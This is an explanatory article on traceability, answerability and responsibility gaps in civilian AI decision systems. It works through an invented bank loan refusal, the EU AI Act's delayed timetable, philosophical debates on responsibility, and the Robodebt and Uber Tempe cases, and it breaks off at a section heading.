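# Traceability and human answerability in civilian AI decision systems

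## What it means to trace a decision and to answer for it

Traceability and answerability are two demands on organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or a medical treatment. A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct it afterwards, from the input data, through the system, to the people who designed, configured and used that system. A person or organisation is answerable for a decision if they have a duty to give reasons for it to someone entitled to demand and judge those reasons. *AI Act*, the European Commission's online overview of the EU law of that name, describes the worry behind both demands: it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular output, so it can be hard to tell whether an applicant for a job or a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. The European Union, the United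 Kingdom and some US states have made parts of both demands legal duties.

### A loan refusal, step by step

In an invented case, a woman applies to her bank, in an EU country, for a €12,000 loan to repair her roof. The bank uses a scoring model licensed from a software vendor. The model takes about forty items of her data, some from her application form and some from a credit bureau (a company that collects records of people's debts), and produces a score between 0 and 1,000. A higher score means that she is more likely to repay. She scores 583, below the bank's cut-off of 600, so the bank's software marks the application for refusal. A loan officer looks at the screen and confirms the refusal, and the bank sends her a letter the same evening. She writes back to ask why.

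Her question is about a decision chain, the ordered steps and actors that lead from a system's design and data to an effect on a person. This chain starts with the vendor, whose engineers chose records of past loans as training data and tested the model before selling it. They know what the tests found, including which groups of applicants get less accurate scores, and they can retrain the model or drop an item of data from it. They have never heard of the applicant and do not know where the bank set its cut-off. The vendor has also stated an intended purpose, which is the use that a system's documentation and instructions say it is meant for. This system is meant to support staff who decide on consumer loans of up to €25,000.

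The bank's risk department set the cut-off. In March, after losses on small loans had risen, it raised the cut-off from 580 to 600, so a score of 583 would have passed in February. The department could reverse this change in an afternoon, but it does not know how the model weighs the forty items, because the vendor treats the weights as a trade secret.

The loan officer sees the score, the recommendation and a short summary of the application. Officers may overrule a recommendation if they write a justification, but this officer handles sixty applications a day and has no information on how the model calculated the score of 583 or why the cutoff is 600.

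The credit bureau's file still shows a telephone bill of €340 as unpaid, although the applicant settled it two years ago. Only she knows that the entry is wrong, and she does not know that it counted against her. The bureau could correct its file but has no reason to suspect an error. Nobody in the chain can therefore fully answer her question alone, because a full answer would need the vendor's knowledge of the weights, the risk department's knowledge of the cut-off, the officer's account of what they looked at, and her own knowledge of the bill.

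In the AI Act, the vendor is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. US state laws use the term "developer". The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds a model in-house and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The applicant is the affected person, about whom the bank makes a decision. The loan officer has no separate role under the Act and acts under the bank's authority, so a rule addressed to "the deployer" applies to the bank but doesn't specify which person there must answer for the decision.

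### Six notions that come apart

Traceability and answerability are easy to confuse with each other and with transparency, explainability, auditability and liability. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, treats traceability, explainability and communication as parts of a broader transparency requirement. Grouping them has a practical basis because, as PANELFIT notes, good records make a system easier to audit and to explain. But any of the six can exist without the other five, and a law that secures one of them may leave the applicant without the rest. Small changes to the loan case can separate them.

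Suppose first that the bank's archive holds everything: the forty items of data, the version of the model, the March memo on the cut-off, the officer's login and the time of the click. The refusal is then traceable. Yet the bank has never told its customers about the model, its contract with the vendor bars all outsiders from the archive, and the model is too complex for anyone to say why those forty items yield 583. No law obliges the bank to give the applicant reasons or money, so even a complete archive does not help her.

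Engineers and regulators sometimes use "traceability" more narrowly. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is a draft European standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. It ties traceability under the AI Act's logging duty to whether an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system ran in the version put on the market and within its intended purpose. The bank's refusal could pass that check even if no record survived of why the risk department moved the cut-off, because moving it changed nothing in the vendor's model. The account is also not intended for the applicant. She needs traceability in the wider sense, which covers the people as well as the software.

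Transparency means that people know a system is in use and have general information about it. A bank could announce on its website that it scores applicants by computer, name the vendor, and list the kinds of data involved, and yet overwrite every score at midnight. Its customers would be well informed about the system, but nobody could reconstruct an individual refusal. Applicants have only the announcement if the model is also opaque and closed to outside examiners and the law gives them no right to reasons or compensation.

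A system is explainable if someone can describe, in terms a person can follow, how it gets from its inputs to its output. The bank would have explainability alone if it replaced the vendor's model with a one-page table that added points for a steady job and subtracted them for an unpaid bill. Any clerk could work out a score by hand, but the refusal would still go unexplained if the bank locked the table away, didn't tell applicants about it, let no one examine it and shredded each worksheet, and the law required nothing more. PANELFIT's guidance adds that an explanation should suit its audience, whether layperson, regulator or researcher, and that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy. It also extends explainability to the human choices around a system, such as the March change of cut-off in the loan case, which mattered as much to the outcome as anything inside the model.

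An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ideally by someone independent of it, and a system is auditable if such an examination is possible. The vendor could let a testing firm submit 10,000 made-up applications and check whether the refusal rates for men and women differ by more than an agreed margin, which the firm could do without looking inside the model or seeing any real customer's records. If the firm reports to the vendor in confidence, the model is auditable, but the applicant learns nothing about her own refusal and nobody has any obligation to her.

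Unlike the notions above, answerability is a relation between people, and no property of the software can supply it. Suppose national law lets the applicant bring the bank before a complaints board, which can demand reasons and declare them inadequate but cannot award money. The bank sends a manager. The records are gone, the model is opaque and closed to examiners, and the bank had never disclosed that it used one. The manager can tell the board only that the score was too low. Missing records make the answer poor but do not cancel the bank's duty to answer, which it has failed to meet.

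Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It can exist without fault or explanation. A statute might require the bank to reimburse every refused applicant who borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and repays on time for the extra interest. Nobody would need to check the archive, if there were one, or find out what the model did. The applicant would have her money but still not know about the telephone bill, which might lead to another refusal.

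### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the broadest law relevant to such cases. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry the strictest duties, followed by systems subject mainly to disclosure requirements. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

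A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications and scoring exams. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points its members to the entry on credit, which covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. That entry covers the vendor's model in the loan case.

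The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, sets out the stages in which the Act applies. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start that day too, but three weeks earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

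The legislature moved the dates because the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, and because member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures the Act requires. It reasoned that keeping the original date would have added compliance costs that outweighed the benefit of keeping it.

Under the same amending regulation, if the vendor lawfully sells a first copy of its model before the duties begin, it may keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly.

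### The missing standards

The standards are technical but carry legal weight. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft them, and its officials observe the work but do not write the text. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden of proof then moves to the public authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. In practice, the drafters will therefore have much influence over what counts as a sufficient log or adequate human oversight.

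In May 2023 the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the April 2025 deadline. The Parliament's briefing gives the next deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates. In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

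One standard has been published so far. EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July, covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for developing and maintaining its systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, listed standards for logging, transparency, human oversight and risk management as still under development in July, and the Parliament's briefing reported no further publications by October.

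The new timetable is tight for logging, the subject closest to traceability. CEN sent its draft standard out for comment on 28 May 2026 and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for listed uses begin. EN 18286 took another three months to gain legal effect after adoption. At that pace, providers would have about three months to work with the logging standard before they had to comply, and any further delay would use up that time. The drafting has also drawn criticism for a lack of openness, and on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who heads the EU's complaints office, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

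### The main laws on 6 December 2026

If the bank refused the loan today, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet protect the applicant, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, would. Some GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which are taken without meaningful human involvement, and it is uncertain whether the refusal was one because the loan officer quickly confirmed it. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR and recently loosened it. In guidance on the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the British government says that organisations may take solely automated decisions in more circumstances, but must inform people, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request.

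| Law | What it governs | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | AI systems, by level of risk; duties for providers and deployers | Partly applicable. High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| GDPR (EU) | Use of personal data, including solely automated decisions | Applicable since 25 May 2018 |
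| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same field in the UK, with wider permission for solely automated decisions | New rules on automated decisions in force since 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated systems in important decisions about people | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated decision rules | Businesses' use of automated technology for significant decisions about people | Adopted; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
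| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software | Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026 |

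## Answerability and the responsibility gap

The applicant has asked her bank for reasons, and the bank may well send some. Whether it is answerable depends on what she, or someone acting for her, can do with them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition.

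All these elements must be present. Publishing information about the scoring model is not enough, because no particular forum examines it. A standard letter of reasons sent from an address that accepts no replies is not enough either, because it informs the applicant but gives her no way to question the reasons.

Answerability includes the same steps as accountability up to the judgment, but not the consequences. Bovens includes consequences in accountability because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information, but he accepts weak ones. Bad publicity counts, and so does the report of an ombudsman who can only recommend changes, if a parliament may then put pressure on the agency. A complaints board that cannot award money might therefore meet his test, provided that a bad verdict would reach the newspapers or the bank's supervisor.

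A forum must also decide whom to question. This is difficult when so many people have contributed to an organisation's conduct that an outsider cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, which would spare the applicant from finding out who moved the cut-off. It can call the person at the top, who then questions subordinates down the chain of command. It can hold any one member to account for the whole organisation's conduct, although he thinks this is suitable only in special cases, such as a cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the fairest method when the forum may impose penalties. In the loan example, the forum would then need to question people at the vendor and the credit bureau as well as at the bank.

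### Answering, blame and causation

A person or organization can be answerable for an outcome without being to blame for it, and can cause an outcome without being answerable or to blame. The credit bureau contributed to the refusal by listing a settled telephone bill as unpaid. If the telephone company never reported the payment, the bureau may not be to blame, but the applicant could still reasonably ask it to explain the entry.

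The philosopher David Shoemaker separates similar notions. As Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, summarises his view, to hold someone accountable is to judge their regard for other people, and to attribute an action to them is to treat it as an expression of their character. Answerability concerns their judgment. A person is answerable for an act if they could in principle give their reasons for doing it instead of something else. (Shoemaker's "accountability" is thus close to blameworthiness, while Bovens uses the same word for a duty to explain.)

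On this test, the risk department is answerable for the cut-off because it had reasons for choosing 600 instead of 580. The weight that the model gives to an unpaid bill is a harder case. The vendor's engineers know the weight, but they did not choose it. The training process produced it from records of past loans, so the engineers can give reasons for their choice of data and method, but not for that particular number.

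Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, argues that answering comes before blame. In *Answering for Crime*, he says that once the prosecution has proved an offence, the defendant has to answer for it, and a defence such as self-defence is an answer that prevents conviction. On this view, a duty to answer does not presuppose guilt, so the bank can owe the applicant its reasons even if those reasons are good.

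### The argument for a gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea, and his argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. An ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, which gives the operator control of it and therefore responsibility. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
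3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Nobody can therefore justly bear responsibility for what such a machine does.

The manual, even an unwritten one, divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can list what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can show that the lift had altered its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum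 in the long run, but that does not settle who is responsible for this failure.

In his account, programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, but someone who trains a neural network gets a large table of numerical weights and can only infer from test inputs what the network has learned. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, those tests go out of date. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so its makers have to let it make mistakes.

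The loan model fits this description only in part. The vendor trained it before selling it, and until the vendor replaces that version, the same forty items will produce 583 every time. The bank does not know the weights because the vendor claims them as a trade secret, an arrangement the two companies could agree to change. The argument is strongest for machines that keep adapting after deployment, and many systems that score people do not.

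### Objections and replies

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) disputes the claim that responsibility requires knowledge and control. People do not fully know or control their own conduct either, yet we hold one another responsible. Psychologists have found that stereotypes, hunger and fatigue influence choices without the chooser's awareness, and that people often invent reasons afterwards. The paper justifies holding people responsible by its effects, since those who have to face questions and resentment learn to act more responsibly. Some of the evidence is shaky, including experiments in which a briefly shown flag or word seemed to change votes and donations, and the paper acknowledges a dispute over whether such results can be reproduced. But the general point that people misread their own motives does not depend on those experiments.

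They still find a responsibility gap, but attribute it to a lack of vulnerability. Holding people responsible works because they are vulnerable to the anger of those they have harmed. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and large organisations shield their staff from the people affected. The vendor's engineers, for example, will never meet the applicant or read her letter.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person can be answerable for a harm without having had control over it, though blame still requires fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who dismissed this as bad luck would show contempt for the parents. The driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care, even if he can say little more than that he did his best. In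 general, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Shoemaker holds that this driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing in the driver's judgment. Kiener responds with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver, the next best thing to avoiding the accident is to answer for it. Kiener regards this as the best account of what we expect of such a driver, but not as a conclusive proof.

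If he is right, the loan case has too many answerable people. The engineers, the risk department, the officer and the bureau all contributed to the refusal, and each had some duty to guard against wrongful refusals. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance" and sees a dilemma in it, because it is impractical to question everyone and arbitrary to single out a few. This is the problem of many hands again, except that no one involved can claim to be exempt. He accepts that there may be no one to blame in such cases, but asks why anyone would need blame once a fair system of answering was in place.

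A different objection grants that nobody could foresee the particular error, but holds that whoever decides to deploy a predictably unpredictable machine is responsible for what follows. Vallor and Vierkant credit this objection to Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson. Matthias concedes something close to it in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without adequate warnings. He replies that society cannot do without learning machines. Others add that refusing a useful system that is becoming safer overall would be a mistake.

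Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend responsibility gaps by arguing that people already accept them elsewhere. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same from AI if its failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this argument nearly assumes what is in dispute, because it is unclear whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges.

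The claim that such a system is necessary also depends on its use. Matthias gives the example of a machine that detects lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist, where the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. A bank has other ways to assess a roof loan, such as a one-page points table, though this is perhaps less accurate. A bank that prefers a model its own staff cannot read has made a choice and can give its reasons.

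*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that there is a responsibility gap, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) presents Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine cannot appropriately be held responsible either, then the demand to hold someone responsible was never legitimate, so there is still no gap. This works well enough for blame, since nobody deserves blame for a lightning strike, but it is less convincing for answers. A loan applicant's wish for reasons does not become illegitimate because the bank has organised its lending so that no employee can supply them.

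Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people guilt, but a routine loan refusal is hardly a tragic choice.

Finally, someone could close a gap by volunteering. Kiener and David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, much as a promise creates an obligation. The bank's head of lending could announce that she will answer for every refusal, whatever caused it. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can reply, drawing on his later work, that she was already answerable, along with many others, and that her declaration allows people to single her out without injustice. Vallor and Vierkant complain that the proposal does not fully explain why it matters who comes forward. The proposal also depends on finding a volunteer,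 unless the bank makes the duty part of the job.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. Matthias described what they call a culpability gap, in which everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. Learning machines make such gaps worse, but bureaucracies and companies can produce them without any AI. In the loan case, everyone who contributed to the refusal lacked information that others held. That is a fairly good excuse, but it does not cover the decision someone at the bank made to have an officer handle sixty applications a day without knowing how the model works. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates no culpability gap and that the real gaps concern accountability and active responsibility.

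A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because she relied on an opaque system. Similarly, if the applicant telephoned, the loan officer could tell her little more than that her score of 583 was below 600. That would be a loss even if the refusal were correct, because people who cannot discuss their reasons are unlikely to notice when those reasons are bad.

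The public accountability gap concerns public bodies, which owe explanations to forums such as courts and parliaments. Case workers used to exercise discretion face to face with citizens. Automation has moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose work courts and the public rarely see. The bank's refusal falls outside this gap because the bank is private. If a city council ran a home repair fund with the same vendor's model, councillors could question the fund's director about a refusal, but the vendor could decline to tell the councillors or the director how the model weighs the data.

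An active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong. People who design or use a system may not see that preventing harm is part of their job, or may see it but lack the ability or motivation to act. An engineer who knows that the vendor's system scores some groups of applicants less accurately, but considers this the bank's problem, has not recognised the duty. A loan officer who suspects that an application deserves a second look, but has dozens more to finish that day, recognises the duty but lacks the time to fulfil it.

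Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting one technical or legal tool to close all four gaps. Software that explained the score would help the officer talk to the applicant, but it would not make the engineers care about accuracy. With a right to compensation, the applicant could be paid while the officer was still unable to explain the refusal. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for meaningful human control, so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and capacities, though they only sketch how to do this.

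### Robodebt

Opacity may not be the main source of these gaps, because they can also arise from a calculation that anyone could check by hand. The Australian government used such a calculation from 2015 to 2019 to search for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income the person had declared to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency claimed a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old.

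Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person seems to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The method is easy to follow, but it can produce false debts for anyone whose earnings vary.

It was also unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the invalid debts at A$1.76 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, then led a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. In her July 2023 report, she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had introduced the scheme to save money,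 but the commission put its net cost at about A$565 million.

The commission found that officials had been able to avoid answering at almost every stage. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the existing legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. From 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the responsible department did not appeal and kept using the method. Officials also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

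Consequences for individuals came later still. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In a sealed chapter, she referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times in all.

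Robodebt had the forums that Bovens requires, and their members could ask questions and pass judgment. But the departments did not give them truthful information, and their judgments had no effect beyond the individual case. A readable formula could not make up for either problem. It did help tribunal members and welfare advocates, who could see what was wrong with the method as soon as they understood it. With an opaque model, they would first have had to work out what it did.

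### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash.

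The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers and failure to counter their tendency to stop watching an automated system that usually works. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor had already found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of probation.

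The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern before the indictment, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez is an imperfect example, because she could have braked and was not watching the road. Her fault does not explain why she alone had to answer in a criminal court for a failure with several causes. Uber answered to the safety board, which questioned its staff and published its criticism but can only recommend changes. The company also settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

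The loan officer is in a similar position. In a well-kept archive, the officer's login and the time of the click are the easiest records to find, while the reasons for the cut-off are in a risk department memo and another company holds the model's weights. An investigator who followed the clearest record would identify the person who had the least time and information to decide differently.

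## Meaningful human control outside the military

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address the four gaps through meaningful human control, the requirement that humans, not machines, remain in control of and morally responsible for what an autonomous system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers have since applied it to cars, hospitals and recruitment.

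### The weapons debate

In 2011 a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting a drone attack based on its own sensor data, without asking a human, as "only a small technical step". The note said this would be lawful if the software correctly applied the laws of war. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, objected that a government promise of "human control" ruled out very little, since a human would set some parameters of any mission. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under this standard, the people planning and launching an attack must know enough about the target area, why the system suggested a target, and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who plan and launch it must be accountable for the outcome. The loan officer's click would count as a positive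 action, but the officer lacks the information needed to meet this standard.

People were soon using "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack, as *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), instead calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states would secure partly by limiting in advance the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A later draft also required traceability and explainability, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026).

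Civilian decision systems have no talks comparable to those at the United Nations on AI weapons. The group in those talks adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but states read it differently. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct control. In preparatory talks for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control, while Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs. On 21 November the conference agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Any single country can block a decision at the conference.

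### Guidance control

While diplomats argued over wording, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what such control would consist of. They started from a theory of human action that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The theory is compatibilist, which means it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain chemistry. A theory that grounds responsibility in a special human power to escape such causes might imply that any delegation to a machine destroys responsibility, but a compatibilist doesn't have to accept that.

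Fischer and Ravizza say that a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. They look at the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process that led her to act, and set two conditions:

1. The mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Faced with strong reasons to act differently, it would recognise them and lead her to act on them in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances.
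2. The mechanism is her own. She sees that her choices affect the world and that other people may have moral reactions to her because of this, and she has good evidence for both beliefs.

An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help, and know he ought to help, but be unable to leave the house, so his mechanism fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well enough, but the reasons are somebody else's, so the second condition fails. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the second condition, because she knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result.

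The philosophers then count a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. In the loan case, the mechanism behind the refusal consists of the model, the bank's software and the staff who use them. Each of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions applies to this whole mechanism.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to vary with the facts. For example, if rain interrupts a Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows last year's match between the same players, a viewer who mistakes it for the live match might conclude that Federer has won. Even if this turns out to be right, the viewer did not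 know it, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

A system can give correct results by accident. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies sorted new photographs successfully, but it was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures in its training data. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires checking what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as how often it has been right.

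The loan refusal fails such a test on one fact, the applicant's telephone bill. She has paid it, but the model received an unpaid bill as input, just as it would have if she had not paid. The model may have processed that input perfectly, as an aircraft's computer may correctly process a reading from a faulty sensor. But the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the credit bureau's file.

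A system can make an error and still be under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require sufficient responsiveness and accept that someone may have to set a threshold, which can be stricter in healthcare than in a shop. They give no figures, and their theory cannot determine where the threshold should be. A bureau that misses one payment in 10,000 might meet it, while one that misses one in twenty might not.

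Statistical scoring also makes it harder to judge whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. Suppose that 90 of every 100 applicants with a score of 583 would repay. The model cannot tell them from the other ten, so the bank refuses all 100. The refusals serve the bank's aim of limiting its total losses, but an applicant with that score would be refused whether or not she was going to repay. Whether the system tracks the relevant reasons therefore depends on whether the bank's total losses or her own prospects should count.

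The definition requires the reasons to be human, but they can belong to an operator, a designer, a programmer or a legislator, and they can be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon does what she wants, so it meets the tracking condition, and she is plainly culpable.

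### Tracing

Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may have been unable to control the car when he crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink, knowing that he would drive.

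When a machine is involved, responsibility for an outcome may trace back to several people. An airline pilot, for example, relies on a collision avoidance system in emergencies that unfold too fast for human judgment. He ought to check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the system will let him do what he should. If he could have done so and did not, responsibility for a later collision may trace back to that omission. He also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to them if they failed in their work. Designers therefore have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly hard.

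The traced person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. They must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of endorsement as well as understanding, so the person must accept the system's conduct as partly their own. The two writers intend the condition to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards, since a person with both kinds of understanding has the means and motive to intervene early.

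The tracing condition differs from traceability. The bank could have an archive that lets an investigator reconstruct every refusal but no employee who understands what the model can do, or it could have such an employee and no archive. The condition also does not require the traced person to talk to anyone. An engineer who fully accepted her responsibility would satisfy it even if the applicant never learned her name.

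In the loan case, different people have the two kinds of understanding. The engineers know where the model goes wrong but may consider this the bank's problem. The risk department knows that customers will hold the bank responsible but doesn't know where the model goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between programmers and commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. The bank could close this gap without learning the model's weights, because the condition requires knowledge of capabilities and effects. The vendor could share its test results with one senior person in the risk department, and the bank could make her responsible for acting on them.

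### Proximal and distal reasons

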